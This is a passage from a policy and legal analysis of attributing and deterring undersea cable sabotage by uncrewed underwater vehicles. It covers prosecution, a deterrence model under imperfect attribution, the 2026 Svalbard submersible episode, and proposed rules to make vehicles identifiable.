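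That argument might help a navy justify boarding a private boat that it had caught launching a UUV at a cable in mid-ocean. It helps little once the boat has gone, because the vehicle has no crew or passengers to commit piracy. If the boat turned out to be a government ship with a naval crew, boarding it would have violated its immunity. Stretching the definition of piracy could also encourage other states to board ships on weak evidence and call the crews pirates. Finland's reliance on effects is a better basis for a trial, though it gives no comparable right to board.

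### Whom to try when nobody was aboard

An uncrewed vehicle has no captain or bosun to charge, so prosecutors would have to look for the people who launched it, planned its mission or gave the order. Their location need not matter. If a court accepts jurisdiction because the cable's failure caused harm in its country, it can apply the same reasoning to an officer who entered the coordinates from a thousand kilometres away.

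Knowledge might be easier to prove in an AUV attack than in the anchor cases. The Fitburg's captain could say that nobody had noticed the anchor. Someone who programs an AUV with a cutting disc to stop at a cable's exact position leaves a written record of the plan, if investigators can recover it. A vehicle that selects its own target gives its operator only slightly more deniability. Anyone who releases one near cables probably expects damage, and under Finnish law that expectation is enough for intent.

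The engineers who built the vehicle are much less likely defendants. A programmer who wrote general navigation software for a survey company has no reason to expect sabotage. One who trained a system to recognise and cut cables might expect it, but could say the system was meant for a repair ship. Prosecutors would need messages or testimony showing that the programmer knew about the attack.

In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. The court could not establish who had fired the missile, but it convicted the men for helping to obtain and deploy the launcher. It tried them in their absence because Russia would not hand them over. The people who brought a UUV to the coast could face a similar case. However, the Dutch investigators had intercepted phone calls, photographs of the launcher on the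 road and many witnesses. A small team working inside a naval base would be less likely to leave such evidence.

Naval defendants could also claim immunity for official acts. The tribunal in the Italian marines arbitration decided that India could not prosecute the marines because they had acted as Italian officials. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar claim from Kuznietsov in the Nord Stream case, so the law is unsettled. An officer who pleads that he was only doing his official duty also implicates his government, because he tells the court which state sent the vehicle.

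## Acting on uncertain attribution: deterrence and public blame

A government whose gas supply has just failed may have to respond within days, whereas a criminal court can spend years on a damaged pipeline and acquit the defendant if doubt remains. If the government waits for certainty, other states may conclude that they can attack cables and pipelines safely, but acting on a guess may punish a state that did nothing.

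Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this choice mathematically in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the mathematics is not specific to them. It suits a cable cut by an unknown UUV quite well, because there too the victim sees damage and clues but not the attacker.

### The players and what they want

The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. It gains x if it attacks and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so x measures the gain from attacking relative to the loss from retaliation.

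The defender loses K if somebody attacks. It gains y from retaliating against the guilty state, for instance by discouraging later attacks. Retaliating against an innocent state brings y − 1, a loss because y is less than 1. Each attacker knows its own x and the defender knows its own y, but the others know only how likely the different values are.

The defender cannot see who attacked and receives only a noisy signal, s, which stands for all the evidence it has. On the seabed, that might be the marks on a cable, a sonar recording and the tracks of nearby ships. The signal appears with probability πᵢ(s) if attacker i was responsible and with probability π₀(s) if nobody attacked. One possible signal, the null signal, means everything looks normal.

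Suppose that, before any evidence arrives, the probability that i attacked is qᵢ and the probability that nobody did is q₀. Bayes' rule then gives the defender's posterior belief, the probability that i is guilty in light of the evidence:

βᵢ(s) = qᵢπᵢ(s) / [q₀π₀(s) + q₁π₁(s) + … + qₙπₙ(s)]

where n is the number of potential attackers. Retaliating against i is worth y − (1 − βᵢ) on average, so the defender does it only if βᵢ is above 1 − y. A defender with a y of 0.20 has to be more than 80% sure.

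Attackers have a cutoff too. Attacker i attacks if

xᵢ > Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] rᵢ(s)

where rᵢ(s) is the probability that the defender retaliates against i after signal s. The right-hand side is the extra risk of retaliation that comes from attacking. Only the extra risk counts, because a state may suffer mistaken retaliation even if it does nothing. If its risk is 5% when it holds back and 35% when it attacks, it will attack if the gain is worth more than 30% of the cost of retaliation.

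### Three kinds of mistake

A false alarm occurs when the defender perceives an attack that didn't happen. On the seabed, the usual cause would be an anchor accident that looks like sabotage.

In a detection failure, somebody attacks and the defender notices nothing unusual. Baliga and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while the Iranians blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers. A cable owner who logs sabotage as an ordinary fault makes the same mistake.

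Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998, American investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The Nord Stream bombing may be a seabed example. The Spokesman-Review notes that many people initially blamed Russia, before suspicion moved to a Ukrainian officer.

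### Two broken cables

In a hypothetical case, a data cable fails and the defending government thinks there is an 80% chance that it was an accident, a 15% chance that state A attacked the cable and a 5% chance that state B did.

In one version, investigators find that a ship linked to A dragged its anchor across the cable even though the anchor's lock worked, and kept going after the coastguard called. They would expect evidence like this in 2% of accidents, 60% of attacks by A and 5% of attacks by B, since B might have hired the crew. In the other, they find a clean cut and no ship nearby. They would expect that in 1% of accidents, perhaps because a repair crew made the cut, and in 30% of attacks by either state.

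| Explanation | Before the evidence | Chance of the anchor evidence | After the anchor evidence | Chance of a clean cut with no ship | After the clean cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| State A | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| State B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Multiplying each explanation's prior probability by the chance of the evidence under that explanation gives 0.09 for A, 0.016 for an accident and 0.0025 for B. These products add up to 0.1085, and A's share of that total is 0.83.

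The government can be about equally sure that there was an attack in both versions, 85% with the anchor and 88% with the clean cut. But if it needs to be 80% sure that A was responsible before blaming it, only the anchor evidence is enough. An attack by either state is equally likely to leave a clean cut, so A remains three times as likely as B to be responsible.

The answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities. The ICPC attributes less than 1% of cable faults to deliberate damage. If the government started with a 99% probability of an accident and split the remaining 1% between A and B in the same ratio, the anchor evidence would raise A to only 18%. A 20% starting probability of an attack makes sense in a crisis, or when several cables fail on one day, as long as nobody counts the crisis or the cluster of failures again as new evidence.

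### How one aggressive state emboldens the others

Suppose A has become more aggressive. The government raises its prior probability for A from 0.15 to 0.25 and lowers its prior for an accident to 0.70. Given the clean cut, the probability that A was responsible rises to 0.77 and the probability for B falls from 0.22 to about 0.15, although nothing about B has changed.

This could give B more reason to attack. If the government were willing to impose a minor penalty on any state it thought at least 20% likely to be guilty, B would have faced the penalty before but would now escape it. Once B attacks more often, A becomes a little less suspect after each incident, which encourages A to attack more as well.

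Baliga and colleagues call their main finding strategic complementarity. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as often as before. This escalation is limited because suspicion is relative. If attackers A and B both doubled their attacks, each would look as guilty as before compared with the other, and an accident would look less likely. Neither would avoid retaliation more often, so they would have no reason to escalate further. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would want to change alone.

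A defender that watches only its worst enemy makes it easier for other attackers to avoid blame. Baliga and colleagues criticize the 2018 American cyber strategy on these grounds, because it concentrated on Russia and China. European governments that expect every seabed attack to come from Russia run the same risk.

An attacker can also imitate another state. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Other things being equal, the best state to imitate is one whose attacks are frequent and easy to detect and identify, because evidence against it is the most convincing. A navy with a distinctive and well-known UUV would be easy to frame.

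### When better evidence backfires

It seems obvious that better attribution should deter attacks. In the model it usually does, but there are exceptions.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence | What it might look like on the seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Helps | Owners quickly share proof that an anchor accident was an accident |
| More detected attacks, all of them traced to the right state | Helps | A sensor records a vehicle whose sound a navy already has on file |
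| More detected attacks, with identification as good as before | Helps | The same sensors cover more of the cable |
| Missing an attack instead of detecting it but being too unsure to punish the culprit | Helps | An operator never learns of an attack that would only have confused investigators |
| More detected attacks that look like somebody else's | Can backfire | Sensors find more vehicles of a type that several navies own |
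| Extra certainty about evidence that was already enough | Can backfire | Investigators discover a trace that one navy's tools sometimes leave |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate detection without identification by imagining Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the attackers. Iran retaliates if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Initially it misses a third of the attacks by each country. Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses half. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate, and one that looks Saudi is always Saudi.

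Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it was missing, but they look Saudi. It can no longer trust that an apparently Saudi attack came from Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating after such attacks, and Saudi Arabia starts to attack at every opportunity. Some of these attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an apparently Israeli attack came from Israel drops to 67%, and it stops retaliating after those too. Israel and Saudi Arabia now both attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

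Cable owners face a similar danger. Fibre sensing might reveal that a UUV visited a cable without showing whose it was. Such detections would weaken deterrence if they made investigators less sure who was responsible for attacks they could previously attribute.

Evidence that identifies an attacker with certainty can weaken deterrence, as an example with a single attacker shows. Suppose American investigators see signs of an attack from North Korean servers 75% of the time when North Korea attacks and 25% of the time when nobody does. They then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses and can find it in a quarter of real attacks. When they find the code, they are certain. But they now see the server signs without the code in only half of real attacks, and still 25% of the time when nobody attacks, so those signs alone are weaker evidence than before. North Korea can expect to get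 away with an attack more often, and in the example its attack rate rises from 25% to 33%. As Baliga explained in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), a defender with better intelligence expects a real attack to produce better evidence, and so doubts weaker evidence.

These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A defender that improves its sensors in secret can only gain, because it retaliates more accurately and gives nobody a reason to change tactics. The results also cover only deterrence, and a cable owner will still want to know about every attack for other reasons, such as finding the remaining explosives.

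### Deciding in advance how much proof is enough

A government can deter more attacks if it commits beforehand to a policy on retaliation. Once an attack has done its damage, the government may prefer to let the matter drop, but a state deciding whether to attack will be more cautious if it knows that the government has bound itself to respond.

The best policy can be to retaliate more after strong evidence but less after weaker evidence. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off". In another of Baliga and colleagues' examples, a defender that hasn't committed to a policy in advance retaliates half the time after both middling and strong evidence. With the best commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence. The tougher policy deters many real attacks, so a larger share of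 the remaining middling signals are false alarms.

Some analysts want European governments to act faster. Greene, Kagan and colleagues (2026) write in *War Without End*, a report on Russian sabotage for the think tank CEPA, that victims often attribute such attacks ambiguously and almost never retaliate decisively. CEPA's *Hesitation Risks Escalation* opposes requiring a courtroom standard of proof and argues that governments should look for patterns across incidents and act on secret intelligence.

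CEPA is right that secret intelligence should count when ministers decide what they believe, even if the government cannot publish it. Patterns of past incidents are riskier evidence. A record of attacks by A should raise the prior probability that A carried out a new one. But if investigators blamed A for those earlier incidents mainly because of still earlier ones, the reasoning is circular. The record may also include accidents, since officials in several European countries reportedly now think that most of the Baltic damage was accidental. And if a government is known to judge by pattern, B can attack at less risk because it can expect A to be blamed.

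### What the model leaves out

The model ends when the defender retaliates. A real government also has to consider whether the other side will strike back and whether its allies will support it. Baliga and colleagues mention an extension in which a victim hits the wrong state, which then has to work out who hit it. If that state can't, the conflict might not spread.

The model also assumes that a defender who knows the culprit will want to retaliate, which is doubtful for seabed infrastructure. German prosecutors accuse Ukrainian state authorities of ordering the Nord Stream attack. Yet the German government supports Ukraine and has declined to comment on the case, and better evidence would not remove that conflict of interests.

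The model lets attackers imitate others but not otherwise choose what evidence they leave, whereas an attacker on the seabed can use an anchor if it wants an excuse or a UUV if it wants to stay anonymous. The model also treats all attacks alike, although a government might reasonably ignore a cut data cable and respond forcefully to the loss of its main gas pipeline.

The defender does not have to show proof to a judge, an ally or the press, because its own belief is enough to justify retaliation. A government that relies on a secret sensor also has to decide whom to tell.

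### The exercise near Svalbard

British and Norwegian officials faced that choice in spring 2026, when allied forces confronted the GUGI submersibles rehearsing the use of a supposedly traceless weapon near Svalbard. According to the Reuters story carried by MarineLink, the exercise simulated using the weapon in a conflict with NATO, and Russia damaged no cables.

Two cables run from Svalbard to the Norwegian mainland, each about 1,400 kilometres long and lying as deep as 2,700 metres. They carry data from the world's largest satellite ground station. It is unclear from the story whether the exercise took place beside them.

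The details come from two anonymous Western officials, who would not explain how the weapon works. They did not say the submersibles were uncrewed, and GUGI's best-known deep-diving craft carry people. The incident is therefore evidence about covert work on cables, but not about UUVs in particular.

Official statements support part of the account. On 9 April, the Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Statement from Defence Minister Tore O. Sandvik regarding Russian patrols* (2026) named GUGI and said that Russia was developing the ability to map and potentially sabotage infrastructure at significant depths, but it did not mention Svalbard or a new weapon. There is good evidence that GUGI was active in northern waters, but the public case for the weapon rests on the two officials, both from the side that wants Russia to think its secret has been discovered.

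If the weapon exists, it would remove evidence from the cable but not from the rest of the operation. The allies detected the exercise by following the vessels. Now that they know about the weapon, they would also be more suspicious of Russia after an unexplained failure at 2,500 metres than they would have been a year earlier. This could help another state with a similar device, because Russia would be the obvious suspect.

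### Telling Moscow and telling everyone else

During the confrontation, British and Norwegian officials took their findings to Moscow to show that they knew about the technology, hoping that Russia would hesitate to use it. The allies told the public only later.

The British defence secretary then announced the operation on 9 April in the *Defence Secretary No9 speech* (2026). Tracking the three Russian submarines had taken 500 British personnel and over 450 hours of flights. Britain also released pictures of GUGI's base and vessels, which probably revealed little about the sensors that had followed the vessels at sea. The speech did not mention the weapon, Svalbard or the private warning.

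A week later, Britain repeated the account to the OSCE, a security organisation that includes Russia. The UK, Norway and the Netherlands' *Joint Statement on Russian submarine activity in the Atlantic* (2026) said the purpose was to be transparent and reduce risk, and told Russia that "you cannot operate in secret". Moscow denied that its vessels threatened British infrastructure, according to V2 Radio's *Three Russian submarines targeted UK cables, defence secretary says*. The weapon, the location and the American role became public only in September, when the two officials spoke to Reuters. Russia's defence ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions.

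A private warning does not fully protect sources. Russia has the most to gain from learning how the allies found out, and it learned from the warning that they had. Its engineers could then look for the sensor, and its security services could look for an informant. Keeping the warning private mainly hides the information from other countries and lets Russia back down without public embarrassment. It also leaves the victim free to do nothing more, which may be why states don't always take such warnings seriously.

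A public statement can deter other potential attackers by telling them that the defender has become better at detecting submersibles, which a private message to the suspected state would not do. It also gives allies and cable companies a reason to prepare. But it makes the suspected state look more suspicious in every later incident, which may encourage others to attack in the expectation that that state will be blamed. Governments can reduce this problem by publicising their general ability to detect and identify vehicles, instead of talking only about Russia.

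Disclosure can also reveal weakness. Thomas (2026), in *UK admits Russian submarines operated over subsea cables for a month*, called the announcement a "startling admission" and noted that Britain had no submarine available to challenge the Russian boats. The British government presented the same events as a success because Russia had failed to stay hidden. Both descriptions are fair, since the allies could watch the submarines but watching them did not make them leave quickly.

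The allies could go public relatively easily in April because they accused Russia only of being there and of what it seemed to be preparing. They had followed the submarines continuously and did not need to explain a broken cable. Blaming a state for damage takes more evidence, and governments have sometimes hinted at a culprit instead. After two Baltic cables failed in November 2024, ministers spoke of Moscow's hybrid activities without saying that Russia had cut the cables, as *European governments point finger at Russia over Baltic cable cuts* described. Swedish investigators later could not establish whether the crew of the ship Yi Peng 3 had acted on purpose. Such a hint gives a government little protection if the break was an accident, because most listeners will remember it as an accusation.

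Public blame is also a mild form of retaliation. In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a weaker one can undermine deterrence, because the defender may use the weak weapon where it would otherwise have used a strong one. Similarly, a culprit gets off more lightly if ministers name it instead of imposing sanctions, but naming it adds at least some punishment if they would otherwise have stayed silent. Silence seems the more common alternative, since European governments have rarely retaliated for sabotage.

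The best time for a government to publish its case is probably when physical evidence can support most of it. The government could release photographs of a recovered vehicle and the results from several laboratories, and keep secret the recording its navy used to find the vehicle. If it has only the recording, it would do better to show it privately to a few allies and warn the suspected state. Ministers may still have to name a suspect without publishing the recording if they expect another attack soon.

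### Would losing a drone start a war?

Retaliation is frightening partly because it can lead to a larger conflict. Experiments on aerial drones suggest that this danger is smaller when the vehicle lost is uncrewed.

For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven short wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Each team of three to five had half an hour to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four randomly chosen teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

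All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four that had lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and a show of force. They still worried about looking weak, but one group agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". Players joked about the lost drone, while those who had lost a crew were angrier and more willing to take risks. Two of the crew teams wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

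Seven games are too few for statistical analysis, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. The difference remained even when the pilot had survived and been rescued, so deaths alone do not explain it.

Real cases fit the pattern. When Turkey shot down a stray drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it, but after Turkey shot down a crewed jet the following month, Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack. These incidents also differed in other ways, which is why the controlled games are useful.

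A coastguard or navy that finds a foreign UUV beside a cable can probably seize or disable the vehicle with less risk of escalation than if it attacked a crewed submersible. The owner can also deny owning the vehicle, which is harder to do when a crew has been captured. If GUGI had people aboard the craft near Svalbard, the allies had to confront it more carefully than they would have confronted an empty vehicle.

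The experiments are less informative about how a country would respond if a UUV damaged its cable or pipeline. Lin-Greenberg's players had lost their own drone and knew who had destroyed it, whereas a government attacked by a UUV may not know who sent it. If nobody died, ministers might be as restrained as the players who lost a drone, but a winter without gas could make the public much angrier than a lost aircraft would. The players were also American and mostly military, while elected politicians would make this decision.

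Lower risks also make drones more tempting to use. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports Lin-Greenberg's view that states are more willing to send drones into disputes and less likely to retaliate when they lose one. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a smaller expected penalty makes an attack more worthwhile. UUVs could therefore lead to more attacks on cables, even if each attack is less likely to start a war.

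Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated drone losses could eventually provoke a less restrained response, especially from a state with few drones. In another wargame, he also found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they thought the rival would not retaliate. A navy that also expects no retaliation may destroy a suspicious UUV it could have recovered, and lose the mission log that might have shown who sent it.

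## Agreements that could keep underwater vehicles identifiable

Once a UUV has damaged a cable, its owner has strong reasons not to admit it. Governments could try to address this by agreeing in advance on rules that make underwater vehicles identifiable. A saboteur would ignore the rules, but if survey companies, scientists and most navies followed them, investigators would have far fewer unexplained vehicles to consider. A few treaties already contain rules of this kind.

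### Surfacing and showing a flag

Article 20 of UNCLOS requires underwater vehicles in a foreign territorial sea to travel on the surface and show their flag. This is the closest current law comes to requiring a UUV to identify itself. Nobody has to record the flag, and a coastal state can enforce the rule only if it notices the vehicle.

The rule can still help against a support vessel. An International Law Association committee concluded in *Submarine Cables and Pipelines Under International Law* (2026) that a ship loses its right of innocent passage if it launches a military device while crossing the territorial sea, and that such devices may include underwater vehicles. The coastal state could then act against a private ship that had launched a UUV, even without finding the UUV.

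Article 20 applies only out to 12 nautical miles, and most of the incidents that worry governments have happened farther out. It is also weaker in international straits, where ships may pass in their normal mode of travel. The committee notes that for underwater vehicles this can mean staying submerged. A UUV passing directly through a strait would not have to surface, although one that stopped to inspect a cable would no longer be in transit.

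### Demanding a ship's papers

Article X of the 1884 telegraph cable convention lets a warship's officers collect evidence about a suspected ship. They may demand its papers and, whatever its nationality, draw up a formal statement of the facts. *Contemporary Legal Challenges Posed by Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment*, a presentation by Park, the Royal Navy's chief lawyer, reproduces the article's text.

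When the United States boarded the Soviet trawler Novorossiisk in 1959 over broken seabed cables, it had established which ship was there and whose it was, but not that anyone had meant harm. The cable companies AT&T and Western Union had complained about the breaks, and an AT&T survey aircraft helped the American warship Roy O. Hale, which sent the boarding party. A US Navy investigation concluded that the trawler might have cut the cables unintentionally. Moscow called the boarding provocative.

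The International Law Association counts only 39 parties to the convention. Article X applies only after a cable has broken, and it does not cover power cables or pipelines. It also exempts warships, so a navy could not use it to demand the papers of another navy's support vessel.

### Tracing an object that nobody claims

The *Seabed Treaty* (1971) contains the only one of these procedures written for an object whose owner is unknown. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Under Article III, any party may observe what others are doing there, as long as it does not interfere. If it finds a suspicious object and cannot tell whose it is, it proceeds as follows:

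1. It notifies the other parties in the region and asks them, and any other party, about the object.
2. If these inquiries identify the state responsible, that state must consult and cooperate, which can include agreeing to an inspection.
3. If they do not, the inquiring state may inspect the object itself, and must invite the states in the region and any other interested party to take part.
4. If serious doubts remain, a party may take the matter to the UN Security Council.

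A sensible way to handle an unclaimed UUV beside a cable would be to ask every state in the region whether it owns the vehicle, and to inspect it with several states present. The owner would have to admit ownership, lie to a treaty partner or refuse to answer. The joint inspection would make it much harder to claim later that somebody had planted the evidence.

But the treaty does not cover a UUV with a cutting disc or an ordinary explosive charge. When the treaty was new, American officials also considered a submersible that could navigate above the seabed to be a ship, even while it rested on the bottom. No party appears to have used the procedure to trace an unidentified object, so nobody knows how well it would work. Russia, a party to the treaty, could also veto any action by the Security Council.

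### Possible new rules

The table lists eight mechanisms that could make UUVs easier to identify. "Author's own option" marks an idea that does not come from a published proposal.

| Mechanism | Who has proposed it | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and physical marking | Author's own option | Inspect vehicles in port and compare them with the register |
| Acoustic identification | Author's own option, based on an existing NATO signalling standard | Send a query to vehicles detected near cables |
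| Tamper-resistant mission logs | Author's own option | Compare the number of logs with the number of launches |
| Notice of UUV work near cables | UNCLOS already requires notice of foreign research in an EEZ; a wider duty is the author's own option | Compare notices with sensor contacts |
| Export records | Many states already license exports; a shared tracing service is the author's own option | Audit manufacturers' sales records |
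| Duties on support vessels | Taiwan has legislated on AIS; compulsory launch records are the author's own option | Inspect ships in port |
| Shared sensor data | The International Law Association considers some sharing a legal duty | Difficult, because outsiders do not know what a sensor recorded |
| Standing investigation team | Russia proposed a commission for Nord Stream alone; a permanent team is the author's own option | Record which states give it access and evidence |

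### Registration and marking

A register could list every UUV above a certain size or range, with its maker, serial number, owner and a named person responsible for it. The owner would engrave the registration number on the hull and on several internal parts, so that filing off one marking would not make the vehicle unidentifiable.

Space law offers a precedent for registering UUVs. Under a convention that took effect in 1976, states register with the United Nations the objects they launch into orbit. They give only a general description of each object's function, so they can register spy satellites without revealing much. Leaving a satellite off the register is hard because other states can usually see a rocket launch. It would be easier to leave a UUV off a similar register, because a navy can put one into the water inside a closed dock.

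A covert attacker would use an unregistered vehicle or steal a registered one. Owners would therefore have to report losses within a few days, or the register would lead investigators to the wrong party. Registration would help most in ruling out harmless vehicles. If oceanographers had to mark their gliders with a registration number, the Philippine Navy could identify a stray one in an afternoon and use its laboratory time on unmarked ones. An unmarked vehicle would also be more suspicious than it is now, when many owners have no duty to mark theirs.

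### Acoustic identification

A UUV could carry a small transmitter that responds to an acoustic query with a registration number, much as an aircraft's transponder responds to radar. The technology exists, and in 2017 NATO adopted JANUS, an open standard that lets underwater equipment from different manufacturers exchange short messages by sound, typically over several kilometres. Governments could require every civilian UUV working near a cable to respond to such queries.

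A saboteur would switch off the identification transmitter, but if most lawful vehicles identified themselves, investigators could narrow their search to those that did not. Suppose sensors detect 200 UUVs near a country's cables in a year, 198 of them lawful and two hostile. Without identification, a given contact has a 1% chance of being hostile. If 95% of the lawful vehicles identify themselves and the hostile ones do not, about 12 contacts remain unidentified, which is few enough for a coastguard to investigate, and each has a 17% chance of being hostile.

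The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how reliable the transmitters are. If a fifth of the lawful vehicles failed to answer, the chance would fall to about 5%. An attacker could also copy a lawful vehicle's identification number, so the coastguard would need to check whether that vehicle was supposed to be there. The sensors must also detect the UUV first, which is still the hardest part.

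### Mission logs that the owner cannot rewrite

An owner accused of cutting a cable might want to prove that its vehicle was elsewhere, but few people will trust a log that it could have edited. A chain of hashes, the short codes that investigators already use to protect copied data, would make later editing detectable. The vehicle would combine each new log entry with the previous code to produce the next one:

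hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

Here eₖ is the new entry, hₖ₋₁ is the code after the previous entry and H is the function that calculates the codes. Changing any entry changes every later code, including the last. When the vehicle returned, the owner would deposit only the last code with an independent body. Nobody could work out the route from that code. If someone later accused the owner, the owner could release the log, and anybody could recalculate the codes and check whether the last one matched the one deposited.

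Navies would find this mechanism easiest to accept, because they could keep their routes secret until they needed an alibi. But the code proves only that nobody changed the log after the deposit. An owner could feed the vehicle false positions during the voyage, deposit a code for a fake mission or send out a second vehicle that kept no log. Inspectors could spot missing deposits only if they knew how many launches there had been. A good log can therefore help to clear an honest owner, but the lack of one is weak evidence of guilt.

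### Notice of work near a cable

Article 248 of UNCLOS already requires a state or organisation that wants to do scientific research in a foreign EEZ, including with UUVs, to tell the coastal state at least six months ahead where it will work and what ships and equipment it will use. The United States and several other naval powers hold that this requirement does not cover military surveys.

A wider rule could require anyone operating a UUV within, say, two nautical miles of a charted cable to give the coastal state a few days' notice. The state would need to know which cables and other activities were in the area. In similar discussions about seabed mining, delegations generally agreed in March that mining contractors and the International Seabed Authority should share responsibility for finding out about other uses of the area, according to the Authority's *Report of the FOP Group on Protection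 of Submarine Cables and Pipelines* (2026). Cable owners and UUV operators could share responsibility in the same way, with operators required to check for cables before a survey and owners required to disclose at least some information about their routes.

An attacker might give no notice, or announce a real survey and use it as cover. Using a survey as cover is risky, though, because the notice puts a company and a ship on record near the target. Giving notice would take other operators little effort and would explain many sensor contacts before anyone had to send a patrol boat. The list of notices would need protection, since it would show an attacker when an extra UUV was least likely to attract attention.

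### Export records and support vessels

Many governments already license exports of advanced UUVs. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology, lists uncrewed submersibles that can set their own course without real-time human help. Russia takes part but China does not. The licences could help investigators, but each government keeps its own, and a foreign police force that asks to see them may wait months for an answer.

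A shared tracing service would let an investigator submit a serial number and receive the first buyer's name within days. States could check the service by auditing manufacturers and sending test requests. An attacker could still build its own vehicle or buy one through a front company, and resold vehicles would remain hard to trace. Even so, quickly learning that a vehicle belonged to a university that had reported it lost could prevent a false accusation.

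Support vessels are easier to regulate than UUVs because they have crews and visit ports. The International Law Association reports that in 2025 Taiwan made it an offence for ships to disable AIS and allowed the authorities to confiscate foreign ships used to intentionally damage cables in its territorial sea. Governments could go further and require each support vessel to record when and where it launches and recovers every UUV, and to keep AIS on while any UUV is in the water.

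The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is working to make ships harder to disguise. In May 2026 it approved changes that would give coastal states free access to standard position reports from its long-range tracking system, and it planned to consider adopting them in December. It also approved the use of VDES, a successor to AIS that can authenticate messages, making false positions harder to send. The new VDES rules are expected in 2028. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) describes both measures.

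These systems mostly cover large ships. A state could avoid them by using a submarine, a small fishing boat or a yacht like the Andromeda. Launch records would still help clear survey ships, whose normal work near cables can look suspicious in tracking data.

### Sharing what sensors record

The International Law Association argues that UNCLOS already obliges a coastal state that monitors a cable in its EEZ to share what it learns about possible threats with the other states that have an interest in the cable. These states include the countries the cable connects and the home countries of its owners and operators. The association argues that they have the same duty towards the coastal state.

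The committee derives this from the general duty to have due regard for other states' rights. That is a reasonable reading, but many navies do not think they have such a duty, and the committee cites little evidence that states follow it. The duty could also require states to share information with a state they suspect of attacks. Russia, for example, has its own data cable through the Baltic to Kaliningrad, so it would be entitled to information about threats to that cable, possibly including threats from its neighbours' UUVs.

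States could make sharing detections more acceptable by limiting each report to a time, an approximate position and a broad description such as "small propeller-driven vehicle". This would be enough to compare with notices and ship tracks without revealing how sensitive the sensor was. It would be hard to check whether a navy had shared everything. A covert attacker with access to the shared data would learn which of its visits had gone unnoticed, though the number of countries watching could also deter it.

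### A permanent team of investigators

The closest institutional model is the Investigation and Identification Team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Before 2018, the OPCW could investigate whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who. A joint body with the United Nations had named perpetrators until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself.

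The team investigates cases in Syria where OPCW fact-finders have established that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and which the earlier joint body did not resolve. It names those responsible if it finds "reasonable grounds to believe" they did it, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. In 2020 it blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah, and in 2023 for the chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma. But in 2024 it attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack to Islamic State.

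Russia, Syria and their allies objected that only the Security Council could assign blame, because the chemical weapons treaty does not give the OPCW that power. The treaty does not mention such a power, but it gives the members' conference broad authority to promote compliance, and a large majority voted to create the team. The critics also complained that the team relied on anonymous witnesses and had not visited the sites. This is a weakness, but the Syrian government was partly to blame because it refused to let the team in.

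A seabed team would have better access to the scene, because a broken cable usually lies where the victim or a friendly coastal state can reach it and the suspect cannot keep investigators away. The team could use agreed laboratories, keep a standard custody record and have divers on call. It could report separately on whether there was an attack and who was responsible. The team would be especially useful to small island states, which have no forensic ships of their own.

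The biggest difficulty for a worldwide investigation team would be getting states to share secret evidence. In October 2022, Sweden declined to set up a formal joint investigation team with Denmark and Germany for Nord Stream because it might have had to share information that concerned national security. If three friendly neighbours could not agree to pool their evidence, a worldwide team would receive even less. Politics would be another obstacle. When Russia asked the Security Council in March 2023 to set up an international commission on Nord Stream, only Russia, China and Brazil voted for it. The other 12 members abstained, and several pointed out that national investigations were already under way.

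The OPCW team is also slow. Its report on Douma came almost five years after the attack. A report that late would not help a government decide how to respond to a broken pipeline, but the prospect of one might still deter states that care about being named eventually.

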